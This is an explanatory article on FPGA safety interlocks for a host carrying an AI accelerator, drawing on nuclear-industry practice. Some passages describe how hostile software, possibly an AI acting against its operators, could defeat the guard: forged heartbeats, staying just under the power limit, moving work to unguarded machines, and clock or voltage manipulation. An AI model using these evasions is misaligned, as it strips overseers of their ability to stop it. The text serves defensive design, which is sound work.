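# Safety logic on field-programmable gate arrays and its isolation from the host's clock

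## What is an FPGA, and what does safety logic built on one do?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the buyer sets after manufacture. It contains a grid of small logic blocks and wires, and a data file called the configuration or bitstream determines what circuit they form. Xilinx created the first commercially successful FPGA in 1985, and phone networks and data centres now use many of them. Engineers also use FPGAs for protection, where a small circuit monitors a machine and shuts it down when something goes wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency noted in its 2016 guidance on FPGAs that the satellite, aircraft and transport industries had adopted them before nuclear plants began to.

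A protective circuit of this kind is called safety logic. It checks a computer, the host, against fixed conditions and can force the host into a safe state. This section uses a small imaginary device, the guard, as an example. The guard is an FPGA on its own circuit board, with its own power supply and its own 50 MHz crystal oscillator, a component that produces 50 million regular pulses a second. It sits next to a host with an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The accelerator gets its power through a relay, an electrically operated switch, which the guard holds closed.

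The guard opens the relay if the host's heartbeat, a pulse due every 100 milliseconds, fails to arrive. It also opens the relay if a sensor on the supply line measures the accelerator drawing more power than a limit allows. In either case, the relay stays open until somebody resets the guard by hand.

### Gates, flip-flops and clocks

Digital circuits work with two voltage levels, written 0 and 1. A gate combines them: an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Gates have no memory. Their output depends only on the present inputs, after a short delay. The guard's final decision needs nothing more:

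relay closed = (heartbeat on time) AND (power within limit) AND NOT (already tripped)

Checking whether the heartbeat is on time takes memory, because the circuit has to count. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory that takes in its input at a clock edge, the instant when the clock signal changes level, and holds that value until the next edge. At 50 MHz, an edge comes every 20 nanoseconds. Between edges, the gates compute new values from the old ones, and the slowest chain of gates has to finish before the next edge. All the flip-flops driven by one clock make up a clock domain. A signal from outside the domain isn't synchronized to that clock, so it can change just as a flip-flop is taking it in and leave the flip-flop briefly between 0 and 1, a condition known as metastability.

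The guard's timer is a row of flip-flops holding a binary number, and gates that add one to it at every clock edge. A hundred milliseconds is 5,000,000 edges. Twenty-two flip-flops count only to 4,194,303, so the timer needs 23, which count to 8,388,607. Each heartbeat resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, another flip-flop records the trip. The threshold is slightly above 5,000,000 because no two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency.

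### From lookup tables to a working circuit

An FPGA uses memory to imitate logic gates. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023) explains that its basic element is the lookup table, which stores the output for every combination of inputs. A table with K inputs has 2^K memory cells, and the inputs select which cell is read. The relay decision has three inputs, so it needs eight cells. The cell for "on time, within limit, not tripped" holds 1, and the other seven hold 0. If all eight held 1, the relay would never open, even though the chip's transistors would be unchanged.

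Most commercial chips use tables with four to six inputs, which need 16 to 64 memory cells each. Each table sits beside a flip-flop, and a selector determines whether the table's result passes through the flip-flop. Prefabricated metal wires run between the blocks and meet at programmable switches, which are controlled by more memory cells. This routing commonly takes up half or more of the area of the programmable fabric. Input and output blocks around the edge connect the circuit to signals outside the chip. The configuration is all the settings for the tables, switches and edge blocks.

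The guard would need perhaps a hundred logic blocks. The first Xilinx chip had 64, and *FPGA Architecture* (Kuon, Tessier and Rose, 2008) puts the largest FPGAs of its day at the equivalent of about 330,000.

An engineer writes the design in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL. The text resembles a program, but it describes what each register (a group of flip-flops) will store at the next clock edge. For example, a count becomes zero if a heartbeat has arrived and otherwise increases by one. A synthesis tool translates this description into a netlist, which lists the tables and flip-flops and their connections. A place-and-route tool then places each item on the chip and chooses the wires between them. The true signal delays are known only after this step, so the engineer checks the timing again before the tool produces the configuration, which is loaded onto the board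 through a programming port.

Each step can introduce mistakes. In its *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (2010), the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, recommends simulating the design after every translation with the same test inputs and comparing the results. Exhaustive testing is rarely possible. A few tens of flip-flops can be enough to make it impractical, and the guard's timer alone has more than eight million states.

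Some errors arise because synthesis tools remove logic that looks unnecessary. For example, if the guard has three modes (starting, running and tripped) and stores the mode in two flip-flops, the flip-flops can hold four patterns, one of which is unused. Most tools ignore the unused pattern unless instructed otherwise, so a disturbance that puts the circuit in that pattern can leave it stuck there. The designer has to specify that the fourth pattern leads to "tripped".

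The IAEA considers that engineers can make an FPGA design for a safety task much simpler and cheaper to verify than a microprocessor system. The NRC, however, calls it a common misunderstanding that FPGAs are less complex and therefore inherently safer, because the process that produces the finished circuit is software from start to finish. The IAEA's view seems closer to the truth for something as small as the guard, but the NRC's point about the tools applies to designs of any size. Burzynski (2022), in *Hardware Description Language (HDL) Programmed Device (HPD) Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, reports that engineers can now prove mathematically that the final configuration matches the earlier design stages. Such a proof catches errors introduced by the tools, but not errors in the original description.

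### Three ways to hold a configuration

FPGAs use one of three technologies to store their configuration. Static memory (SRAM) is the most widely used because chipmakers can build it with their standard and newest processes. The table draws on comparisons by Kuon and colleagues and by the IAEA.

| | SRAM | Flash | Antifuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the setting | Memory cells that need power | Charge trapped in a transistor | A permanent conducting link |
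| When power fails | Configuration vanishes | Configuration stays | Configuration stays |
| At power-up | Blank until it reloads from a separate memory | Works at once | Works at once |
| Can it change? | Yes, without limit | Yes, a limited number of times | No; replace the chip |

The blank period matters for a safety device because, according to the NRC, loading can take up to several hundred microseconds, during which the circuits that the FPGA drives may behave erratically. The remedy is a cheap resistor that pulls the relay's control line to "off" until the FPGA takes over, so the guard always starts with the accelerator unpowered.

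SRAM's second weakness is that a power glitch or a stray radiation particle can flip a configuration cell. This changes the circuit itself, whereas a flipped bit in an ordinary computer would corrupt a piece of data. Boutros and Betz describe the usual defence, in which the chip continuously reads back its own configuration and computes a checksum.

Flash configuration cells don't need to be reloaded at every start, but they degrade with age and rewriting. The IAEA gives ten years as an example of how long makers guarantee that the cells will hold their charge, and Kuon and colleagues cite one product family rated for only 500 rewrites. The word "flash" on a data sheet doesn't always mean that a chip avoids the reload, because some chips store the configuration in on-chip flash and still copy it into SRAM cells at every start.

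Once programmed, an antifuse chip keeps its configuration permanently. Its maker cannot test it fully before the buyer programs it, and for some devices Kuon and colleagues report an expected success rate of only 90%. The NRC still sees advantages in one-time programmable chips where nobody needs to reprogram them, because neither radiation nor an intruder can alter the configuration. However, correcting a mistake means replacing the chip. That seems acceptable for a circuit as small and settled as the guard, but less so for one whose rules will change.

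### Processors, microcontrollers and custom chips

A processor fetches instructions from memory and executes them in sequence, so the same circuitry does one job after another, and an operating system usually decides which program runs next. In an FPGA, each function has its own circuit and all of them run at once, so the guard's timer keeps counting regardless of what the power comparison is doing. The IAEA lists software problems that this avoids, including infinite loops, processor overload, badly timed interruptions and illegal instructions.

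A microcontroller is a small processor with its memory and connections on one cheap chip. It could do the guard's work with a page of code and no operating system. But both checks would normally share one stream of instructions, so a fault that hung the power check would stop the heartbeat check too.

The IAEA's list applies only if the FPGA contains no processor. Many FPGAs do contain one, either built into the silicon or assembled by designers from ordinary logic blocks. Any program that runs on that processor is software and has the same kinds of faults as other software.

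A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit, has its circuit fixed at the factory, so it has no configuration to load or lose. It also takes months to make. Kuon and colleagues put the cost of the first working device at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, compared with a few dollars to a few thousand for an FPGA. But by their figures, an FPGA needs 20 to 35 times the area of a custom chip, runs three to four times slower and uses roughly ten times the dynamic power, which is the power spent on switching signals. These penalties don't matter for a circuit of a hundred blocks at 50 MHz. A custom version of the guard would make sense mainly in very large numbers, or as part of the accelerator chip itself.

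### Safe states and trips

The terms for shutdown come from industrial plants. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a safety function as the ability to prevent a hazard, or to detect when one begins and then end it, reach a safe state or limit the consequences. The safe state is the condition the system goes to when a check fails, and a trip is the action that takes it there. For the guard, the safe state is an accelerator without power.

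Many machines have no such convenient safe state. HSE contrasts passive actions, such as removing power, with active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical to stop a reaction, which work only while their own supplies last. Cutting off an accelerator is passive, but it destroys unsaved work and interrupts the machine's service, which could harm people who depend on it.

The guard's relay is de-energise to trip, which means that a live signal keeps the system running and losing the signal shuts it down. The FPGA holds the relay closed by driving current through its coil, so the relay opens if the guard's supply fails or a wire to the coil breaks. The opposite arrangement, energise to trip, sends a signal only when shutdown is due, so a broken wire removes the protection without anyone noticing. Foord and Howard, two safety consultants, explain in their slides *Energise to trip?*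 that de-energising is traditionally seen as favouring safety and energising as favouring availability, because fewer faults cause needless stops. They find the choice less clear-cut than it looks, but they also think energise-to-trip designs can go wrong in more ways.

De-energising does not cover every fault. An FPGA output stuck at 1 or contacts that have fused together will keep the relay closed. Foord and Howard cite failure data for relays in which 80% of failures leave the contacts open, 10% are in the coil and 10% short-circuit the contacts. Open contacts or a dead coil cause an unnecessary stop. Shorted contacts leave the accelerator running after the guard has tripped, and no logic inside the FPGA can correct that. A second relay in series would help. The data describe relays in general, and one that has to break an accelerator's heavy current might perform worse.

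Two more features of the guard follow HSE guidance. The guard is reset by hand because trips should not reset themselves without good justification. It has a separate board and power supply because protection should be sufficiently independent of the system it protects, and HSE lists shared power among the things that can undermine this independence.

### Three adversaries

How useful the guard is depends on the threat. The mildest threat is faulty software, which crashes, hangs or runs out of control without any intent. The guard detects a crash because the heartbeat stops, and a runaway load because the power rises. It misses a fault that leaves the small heartbeat routine running while everything else on the host goes wrong. Timers that check for a heartbeat are called watchdogs, and more demanding versions catch more of these faults.

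Hostile software with full control of the host is harder to guard against. It might be an intruder's program or an AI system acting against its operators, and it controls the operating system, the firmware and every signal the host can emit. It can send a perfect heartbeat indefinitely, so the guard can no longer use the heartbeat to detect a problem. The power limit still works because the sensor and the comparison are outside the host, but software that knows the limit can stay just below it.

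Someone with physical access to the board can bridge the relay with a piece of wire or load a new configuration through the programming port. A person working at a supplier can tamper with the chip or the design tools before the guard is built.

Burzynski argues that once engineers have configured, started and physically secured such a system, an attacker would need to reach the hardware to sabotage it. That holds only if the host has no path to the configuration. Boutros and Betz point out that an FPGA's own logic and built-in processors can reach the circuitry that loads its configuration, a feature meant for changing part of a design while the rest keeps working. If the guard takes its updates from the host over such a path, hostile software may be able to reconfigure it without physical access.

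## Why is a fixed circuit harder to override than software, and how far does that hold?

If the guard takes no updates from the host, hostile software cannot rewrite the guard's configuration and can influence it only through the wires between them. The case for a fixed circuit is that those wires carry very little and the logic behind them can do only one job.

### What hostile software can reach

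An ordinary computer keeps its instructions and data in the same memory. If a program copies an incoming message without checking its length, the message can overwrite neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can replace the address of the next instruction. The processor then runs the attacker's data as a program. In *V&V Techniques for FPGA-Based I&C Systems*, a comparison of how engineers check processors and FPGAs for nuclear use, George and Guerra call the handling of memory addresses a well-known source of programming errors.

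The guard fetches no instructions, so it has no instruction address to replace. Its gates compute the same functions at every clock edge. An input can change the values in the flip-flops, but only along paths already set by the configuration. The heartbeat arrives on a single wire as a 0 or 1, so the guard has no input length to mishandle.

The guard also has no operating system. *A Channel Processing FPGA Board for Building a Protection System* (2024), which describes a small protection board for nuclear plants, points out that checking a real-time operating system can mean analysing hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which the manufacturer may not want to disclose. Any line may contain a flaw. An operating system also offers an intruder ready-made services, such as starting programs and changing permissions. Pure logic has no such services to hijack, as Burzynski argues, so an attacker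 would have to bring in a malicious function as a complete design, made with the engineering tools for that chip.

A protective program running on the host stores its power limit in the host's memory, where software with full control can change it from, say, 700 watts to 7,000 with one instruction. The guard stores its limit in its own lookup tables, and no wire runs from the host to them.

The guard receives three signals: a heartbeat from the host, a power reading from a sensor wired only to the guard, and a reset from a button on the guard's own board. If the power reading is a 12-bit number, hostile software on the host directly controls one of the fourteen input wires.

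The circuit's response time is also fixed. When a reading exceeds the limit, the circuit switches off the relay's current within three clock edges, or 60 nanoseconds, and the contacts then take a few milliseconds to part. George and Guerra explain that a processor's response time depends on the path the program takes, the compiler, the processor's internal design and interrupts, which are signals that make the processor drop its current task. If each heartbeat raised an interrupt, a flood of heartbeats might keep a microcontroller too busy to check the power. The same flood would repeatedly reset the guard's timer, but the power comparison would continue because it has its own gates.

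### Checking every state

The argument's last step is that a small circuit has few enough states for someone to check them all. This is roughly true of the guard, though it is closer to having too many states to check than it appears.

The power comparison has no memory, so a tester can try all 4,096 possible readings. At one per clock edge, this takes 82 microseconds. The rest of the guard has 25 flip-flops, 23 for the timer and two for the mode (starting, running or tripped), not counting a few that tidy up the inputs. These 25 can hold 33,554,432 patterns. Each pattern has eight combinations of the three one-bit inputs (heartbeat, power over limit and reset), which makes about 268 million cases. A simulator that could place the circuit directly in each state and try 50 million cases a second would finish in just over five seconds.

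Testing from the chip's pins is harder, because the tester can only wait for the timer to reach each value. The wait averages about 50 milliseconds, so trying eight input combinations at each of five million timer values would take about 23 days.

Testing every state of a small design is tedious but possible, but it soon becomes impossible as the design grows. With 60 flip-flops, even the simulator that jumps straight to each state would need about 730 years to visit them all once. This is why the NRC accepts complete testing as a substitute for reviewing the whole development process only when a design has no memory and no more than a couple of dozen inputs.

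Mathematical proof can cover the same ground without visiting the states one by one. The guard's most important property is that a trip lasts until somebody presses reset. The rule for the flip-flop that records a trip is:

tripped at next edge = late OR over limit OR (tripped AND NOT reset)

If "tripped" is 1 and "reset" is 0, the bracket equals 1, and so does the whole right-hand side, whatever the values of the timer and the heartbeat. The trip therefore survives the next clock edge and, by the same reasoning, every later edge while "reset" stays 0. The relay rule requires NOT tripped, so the relay stays open. This reasoning holds for all eight million timer values and every future sequence of heartbeats, so under this logic hostile software cannot close the relay again with any pattern of pulses.

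The proof treats the circuit's signals as ones and zeros. It assumes that the clock runs, the voltage is high enough for the gates to work, and the configuration on the chip matches the design.

### False data through permitted inputs

A fixed circuit protects the rule but doesn't ensure that its inputs are true. The proof above still holds for a guard that never trips because hostile software is forging its heartbeat.

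A fixed circuit's protection depends on who produces its input signals. Suppose a designer saved the cost of a sensor by having the host's management software report the accelerator's power over a cable. A hostile host could then report 400 watts while the accelerator drew 900, and the guard would not detect it, even though its comparison was fixed, fast and fully tested. An independent sensor on the supply line prevents this. Even then, the guard limits only power, a proxy for whatever its designers wanted to prevent. Software can still run a forbidden job at 690 watts, below the limit, or move it to a machine that has no guard.

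The host can also trip the guard simply by stopping the heartbeat. A trip is the safe outcome, but hostile software can use it to interrupt the service at any time, and staff who have to press reset ten times a day may look for a way to bypass the relay.

If the host has no route to the guard's configuration and the physical assumptions hold, software on the host cannot change the guard's rule, delay its response or undo a trip, but it can still avoid triggering the rule.

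### The nuclear record

Nuclear plants adopted FPGAs later than the aircraft and satellite industries did, but their safety systems make a useful test because regulators have reviewed them in detail. In March 2009, the NRC approved an FPGA-based system for closing the main steam and feedwater line valves at Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas. According to *The current state of FPGA technology in the nuclear domain* (Ranta, 2012), the system only passes commands from another protection system or an operator to individual valves. It reads no sensors and does not decide when to act. Ranta says this simplicity played a significant part in winning the licence.

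Each Wolf Creek board carries one FPGA with two versions of the logic running side by side. If their results differ, the board sets its outputs to safe values and halts. The chips are flash-based, so somebody could in principle reprogram them. The plant's staff are not allowed to keep the equipment to do this on site, and only the vendor is authorized to change how the system behaves.

Ukraine and Bulgaria have the most installations. The Ukrainian company Radiy has supplied FPGA-based systems there since 2003. George and Guerra list 24 reactor trip systems at four Ukrainian plants, 18 sets of safeguard systems (which start emergency equipment such as cooling) at five plants in the two countries, and eight systems that control and limit reactor power. According to Burzynski, FPGA-based protection systems had replaced the older ones at all 15 of Ukraine's operating reactors by 2022. In Nuclear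 Engineering International, Radiy claims more than 70 safety-critical applications.

An FPGA in a nuclear plant isn't always a fixed circuit in the sense used here. Ranta reports that a large French modernisation project used FPGAs to imitate the Motorola 6800, a 1970s processor, so that the old design could stay in use after the original chips were no longer available. An imitation processor fetches instructions from memory just as a real one does, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to it.

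Burzynski traces how the NRC's approvals dealt with common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its protection. The concern here is that the same design error in every copy of the protective logic could defeat all the copies at once.

| System | Approved | Defence against an error shared by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek valve isolation | March 2009 | Two versions of the logic, made with different synthesis settings |
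| Areva module that ranks competing commands | October 2011 | Tests of every input combination |
| Westinghouse Advanced Logic System | September 2013 | Two versions on each chip, with separate design teams as an option |
| NuScale protection platform | June 2017 | Two kinds of FPGA, alternating between redundant channels |
| Radiy RadICS platform | July 2019 | Different chip technologies and different functions within the system |

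For the Westinghouse platform, however, the NRC found the two versions on each chip insufficient by themselves and required a further review of each application.

Britain's regulator, the ONR, is stricter. Where a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, it accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system. If higher reliability is needed, it expects a second, simple hardware system. Burzynski adds that the ONR does not necessarily consider an FPGA different enough from a microprocessor to serve as that second system.

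Operating experience cannot confirm such numbers. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, a system would have to answer about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. Reactors seldom need an emergency shutdown, so even dozens of installations over two decades will not produce nearly that many demands. The published counts show that regulators in several countries have accepted the technology and that plants keep buying it, but not how often it has failed or been needed.

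The experience from Ukraine and Kansas is decent evidence that fixed logic copes with faults, but much weaker evidence that it would work for the guard, where the monitored machine may be working against the monitor. A reactor's pressure and neutron levels obey physics and do not adjust themselves to stay just below a trip setting, as hostile software might.

### What IEC 62566 requires

The main international standard for such circuits is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Nuclear power plants* (2012), usually known as IEC 62566. It covers circuits that perform "category A" functions, the ones most important to nuclear safety, but not general-purpose chips such as microprocessors.

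The standard covers a design from written requirements through implementation to final validation. It calls for simple logic with predictable behaviour, defensive design, coding rules and a defined state at start-up. Designers must justify their choice of blank chip and any ready-made logic blocks. They must also keep records complete enough to reconstruct the circuit. According to *A Channel Processing FPGA Board for Building a Protection System*, these records include the version of every software tool and the settings used for placing and routing. For category A functions, an independent team does the verification.

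George and Guerra compared this standard clause by clause with IEC 60880, its counterpart for software, and found very few significant differences in the checking they require. The FPGA standard is stricter about reviewing the requirements for gaps and contradictions before design begins, and it requires automated tests unless the engineers can justify doing something by hand. It is less strict about ready-made components, which must follow their supplier's rules instead of the nuclear standard.

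This similarity suggests that the IEC's experts thought circuit design could go wrong in much the same ways as software design. If a fixed circuit were safe by nature, its standard could be much shorter than one for software. The experts' stated aim is also modest, since they seek to avoid hidden faults only "as far as possible".

### How tools undo a safe design

The NRC argues against treating FPGAs as inherently safer, partly because disciplined design methods have not kept pace with the amount of logic that fits on a chip. Its most specific complaint is that engineers in several projects ran into trouble because they had misused automated tools, or because the tools had optimised away redundancy that the engineers had added deliberately.

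It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose the guard's designer worries that a stray radiation particle could flip the flip-flop that records a trip. The standard remedy is to store the trip in three flip-flops, A, B and C, and take a majority vote:

tripped = (A AND B) OR (B AND C) OR (A AND C)

When three flip-flops hold the same bit and a vote sets the output, one flipped bit doesn't change the result. All three receive the same input at the same clock edge, so they always agree in a fault-free circuit. Unless the engineer forbids it, a synthesis tool may therefore merge them into one to remove redundant logic, which reduces the vote to a plain wire. Sample code in the NRC's guidance has this pattern.

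The merged circuit behaves identically to the original as long as nothing breaks, so it passes every ordinary test and can also pass a formal check of logical equivalence. The difference appears only when a particle strikes the one remaining flip-flop and changes "tripped" back to "running". If the heartbeat and power look normal at that moment, the relay closes and the accelerator restarts without anyone pressing reset.

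Ranta describes how a place-and-route tool may also duplicate a piece of logic to avoid running a long wire across the chip. If a random error then hits one copy, different parts of the circuit receive different values, and the system ends up in a state that its designer never considered.

These accidents show how much a tool can change without the designer noticing. Deliberate tampering with a tool is a separate problem.

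George and Guerra describe further difficulties that have no close equivalent in software. Engineers can check a compiler by examining the machine code it produces, at great expense. They cannot do quite the same for the last stages of an FPGA design, because manufacturers keep the place-and-route tools and the configuration format secret. Hardware description languages are also low-level, so a reviewer may struggle to tell from its description what a function is for. A circuit may also hold values in internal loops that nobody can read from outside, so an error there can persist unseen.

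They conclude that neither technology is always easier to verify. Simple logic is easier to verify on an FPGA, but a complicated design with many stages could be harder to check on an FPGA than as a program.

### Restricted designs, outside reviewers and formal proof

The first response to these problems is to keep the design small and simple. The NRC recommends using a single clock where possible and defining an explicit outcome for every combination of inputs. It advises against ready-made blocks from chip vendors unless the designers verify them separately, and it prefers older, stable versions of design tools to the newest ones. As a rule of thumb, it considers an FPGA too big if the design fills less than 30% of it. By that measure, nearly every FPGA on the market is too big for the guard. The NRC suggests that complex programmable logic devices, which are smaller programmable chips,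 can be a safer choice for designs that need little memory.

Sources disagree about how much else may share the chip. Burzynski sees an advantage in FPGAs because designers can place secondary functions, such as self-tests, in a separate area with a separate clock, so that a failure there doesn't affect the safety function. The NRC says that designers cannot isolate the two sufficiently on one chip. It wants everything on the chip verified to the same standard or, preferably, the secondary functions moved to another chip. For the guard, using a second chip is the cautious choice and costs almost nothing. If the guard's owner wants logs and a network connection, the second chip can provide them by receiving the guard's outputs over a one-way link.

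Independent review helps too, but the reviewers need to come from outside the developer's organization. Ranta retells a case from a survey of FPGA projects for spacecraft in which outside experts had to point out errors even though the developer had its own verification teams, separate from the designers.

Formal proof is the strongest check for a circuit as small as the guard, because it covers all inputs, while simulation covers only the ones somebody thought of. Ranta distinguishes between proving that two versions of a design are equivalent, which is now routine and built into many development tools, and proving that the design does the right thing. The second is far harder because engineers write requirements in ordinary English, which someone must translate into formal statements by hand. The project that imitated the Motorola 6800 needed some 20,000 lines of such statements, any of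 which could be wrong. The guard would need perhaps a dozen, including that a trip lasts until reset and that a missing heartbeat causes a trip within a fixed number of clock edges.

A proof has to target the right failure, though. To catch the merged flip-flops, an engineer could specify that the relay stays open even if any one of A, B or C flips, then check the synthesis tool's netlist against that requirement. The merged circuit fails this check. A cruder method is to flip bits in a simulation of the finished netlist, which the NRC encourages, and to read the tool's report of what it removed.

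For Toshiba's reactor monitors, engineers built a library of small elements, such as an adder and a comparator, tested each with every possible input pattern, and assembled the larger designs from them. They could then focus the remaining checks on the connections between elements.

The last reply is diversity, meaning two versions that should not share a mistake. Two circuits synthesised from one description with different settings, as at Wolf Creek, may expose a tool error, but both will contain any mistake in the description. Separate design teams guard against some of those mistakes, but Ranta cites a 1986 experiment as a warning that programs written independently to the same specification do not necessarily fail independently. No kind of diversity helps against false data, because two guards from different makers, with different chips and tools, would both accept the same forged heartbeat.

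### A recent test case: an interlock for MRI scanners

Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues (2026) built a protective circuit for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners on the GateMate, a low-cost German FPGA, and describe it in *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System*. An interlock is a circuit that stops a machine when conditions become unsafe. Scanners usually combine an interlock with separate monitoring software, which tends to degrade over long runs and need restarting. Stopping a scanner is expensive and can be dangerous, because the scanner may lose its helium coolant. The team wanted to put the monitoring and the interlock on one chip.

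The chip receives measurements such as voltages and temperatures as 32-bit numbers and compares each with a threshold that the designers fixed when they synthesised the circuit. If any value is too high, a chain of OR gates raises a shutdown signal one clock cycle, or 25 nanoseconds at 40 MHz, after the last byte of the measurement arrives. Over Ethernet, the slowest connection, the total time is about 3 microseconds. A separate chip handles the Ethernet protocol, and a Linux computer displays the results, so the operating system is not part of the shutdown path.

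Burtsev and colleagues also sent 65,536 messages from the FPGA to a software version of the monitor and back. The round trip averaged 165 microseconds and never exceeded 246. They attribute the variation mainly to Linux, the Python program at the other end and the way the Ethernet chips handle incoming data. The contrast with the fixed 25 nanoseconds fits the argument about response times.

Reloading the whole configuration took 40.48 milliseconds, and the team proposes it as a quick way to refresh a system that has run for a long time, since restarting software takes minutes. That is about a hundred times longer than the several hundred microseconds the NRC gives for loading a configuration, and the chip cannot perform the comparisons while it is blank. The shutdown signal is also active-high, so a dead or reloading chip would leave the scanner running unprotected unless the surrounding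 circuit treats the absence of a signal as a trip. The guard's relay avoids this by opening whenever the FPGA stops driving it, but every reload then causes a shutdown.

The results come from a prototype tested with artificial measurements, before its integration into a scanner. The team built it for systems that run for years, but measured speed, chip usage and reload time, and reports no endurance test. The design uses 3,833 flip-flops, mostly because the monitoring functions share the chip. The number of patterns these flip-flops can hold has 1,154 digits, which is too many to test one by one. The team relied on simulation and on inspecting signal traces, and reports no formal proof that the shutdown path is independent of the rest.

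The team's experience with tools supports the NRC's warning. It moved parts of an earlier design from one manufacturer's software to an open-source toolchain and found that the two interpreted the same hardware description differently in places, including some where the result depended on which of two signals changed first. It concluded that engineers have to retest a design after such a move because they cannot assume it will behave the same way. However, open-source tools address one of George and Guerra's complaints, because anyone can inspect each step from the description to the finished configuration.

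The interlock also takes in more outside data than the guard does. Each measurement arrives in a packet that consists of a protocol code, an identifier and a value, none of which proves who sent it. A compromised device on the scanner's network could keep reporting a normal temperature, and the comparison would accept it every time.

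## What can the host do to safety logic that shares its clock and power?

The proof that a trip lasts until somebody presses reset assumes that the clock runs and the gates get enough voltage. The guard has its own oscillator and power supply, so the host controls neither. A designer could save a few dollars by taking the clock and power from the host's board, or save more by building the safety logic into the host's chip. The logic and its proof would stay the same, but software on the host could then violate the proof's assumptions.

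### The timing condition

A signal has to reach the next flip-flop slightly ahead of the next clock edge and stay steady until then. This short margin is called the setup time. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for this to work. Apart from a constant that depends on the chip, it is:

clock period ≥ flip-flop output delay + slowest logic delay + setup time

The slowest path in the guard is probably in its timer. When the count goes from 4,194,303 to 4,194,304, the lower 22 flip-flops change from 1 to 0 and the 23rd changes from 0 to 1. A carry has to travel through the 22 lower positions first, as it does through three digits when 999 becomes 1,000. Suppose the output delay is 1 nanosecond, the carry takes 12.8 nanoseconds and the setup time is 0.2 nanoseconds. The total is 14 nanoseconds, and a 50 MHz clock allows 20 between ticks.

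If the host raises the clock to 73 MHz, the period shrinks to 13.7 nanoseconds. The carry reaches the 23rd flip-flop just after the next clock edge, so that flip-flop stores its old 0. The other 22 have shorter paths and correctly change to 0, so the timer stores zero instead of 4,194,304. The same error recurs each time the timer counts back up to this point, so it never reaches its threshold of about 5,000,000, and the heartbeat could stop for a week without a trip.

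Lowering the voltage has the same effect because transistors switch more slowly. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation:

gate delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^α

V is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α is a constant, typically between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.4 volts and an α of 1.5, a drop from 1.0 to 0.8 volts makes every delay 1.47 times as long. The timer's delay rises from 14 to 20.6 nanoseconds, which is longer than the 20-nanosecond period of the unchanged 50 MHz clock, so the carry reaches the 23rd flip-flop too late.

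### Slow clocks, fast clocks and low voltage

The timing condition limits only how fast a clock may run. A slowed circuit still computes every value correctly, but the guard's timer measures time only by counting clock edges. At 5 MHz, its 100-millisecond timeout takes one second. If the clock stops, every flip-flop keeps its last value, so the timer never expires and the power check never updates. De-energise to trip doesn't help here, because the FPGA still has power and keeps driving current through the relay's coil.

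Slowing a clock this much can be routine. According to *Voltage Regulation in Distribution Systems with Data Center Loads* (2025), Nvidia's GA100, the chip in its A100 accelerator, supports frequencies from 210 to 1,410 MHz. If a timer counted cycles of this clock and its threshold were set for the top frequency, a 100-millisecond timeout would take about 670 milliseconds at the lowest frequency.

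Raising the clock slightly causes false trips but does not compromise safety. At 60 MHz the guard would count to 5,000,000 in 83 milliseconds and trip before the next heartbeat was due. Above about 71 MHz, the timer's slowest path no longer meets the timing condition and errors begin. Lowering the voltage produces the same errors without early trips as a warning, because the timer counts at the correct rate until it fails.

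The best recent evidence on manipulated clocks comes from trusted execution environments, parts of a processor meant to protect code and data even from a hostile operating system. In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) explain that Intel's version, SGX, protects the code but not its source of time. In the first generation, protected code had to rely on the operating system to read the processor's time counter. Later chips let the code read the counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt the code and change the counter before the code resumes.

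One earlier protocol took the time from a trusted platform module, a separate security chip on the same board. Bettinger and colleagues point out that an attacker can misconfigure that chip to make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. With the clock 32.5% slow, a 100-millisecond timeout would take 148 milliseconds. A clock on a separate chip still depends on the host if the host can configure it.

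One proposed remedy is to have a group of machines check their clocks against one another and against a remote time server. This works as long as hostile software controls fewer than half of the machines. In an earlier protocol, Triad, the machines adopted the fastest clock in the group. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) showed that one compromised machine could spread its false time to the others.

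Chipmakers have since moved some of the protection into hardware. Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, detects when the software managing them has shifted the counter and raises an error. AMD's SEV-SNP can give each virtual machine a counter that the others cannot affect. Arm's TrustZone has its own secure counter and timer. However, *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, reports that researchers regularly find flaws in the software inside TrustZone, and such a flaw can give an attacker control of the timer.

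### Why processors give software these controls

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock frequency and to the square of its voltage, so cutting the voltage by 20% at the same frequency reduces this power by 36%. Most processors save power with dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which lowers both when there is little work to do. The savings are largest when the voltage is barely high enough for the frequency, so manufacturers have an incentive to keep the safety margin thin.

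Tang and colleagues explain that hardware cannot manage power alone because the operating system has the most information about how busy the machine is. Columbia University's *Devices shown to be vulnerable via remote CLKSCREW attack* adds that power management needs access to every component, whatever its security zone, to detect which ones are idle.

Software usually changes the frequency through a phase-locked loop, a circuit that multiplies a steady reference from a crystal by an adjustable number. In the phone that Tang and colleagues studied, the loop multiplies a 19.2 MHz reference to as much as 2.65 GHz. If the safety logic's clock passes through a multiplier that the host can set, the host can change the clock's frequency even though the crystal's stays fixed.

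### CLKSCREW, Plundervolt and V0LTpwn

Fault injection, the deliberate disturbance of a chip so that it computes wrongly, used to require physical equipment such as lasers or soldered wires. In 2017, Tang and colleagues did it with software alone. Their attack, CLKSCREW, needed only a malicious driver in the operating system's kernel on a Nexus 6, a phone with an Arm processor.

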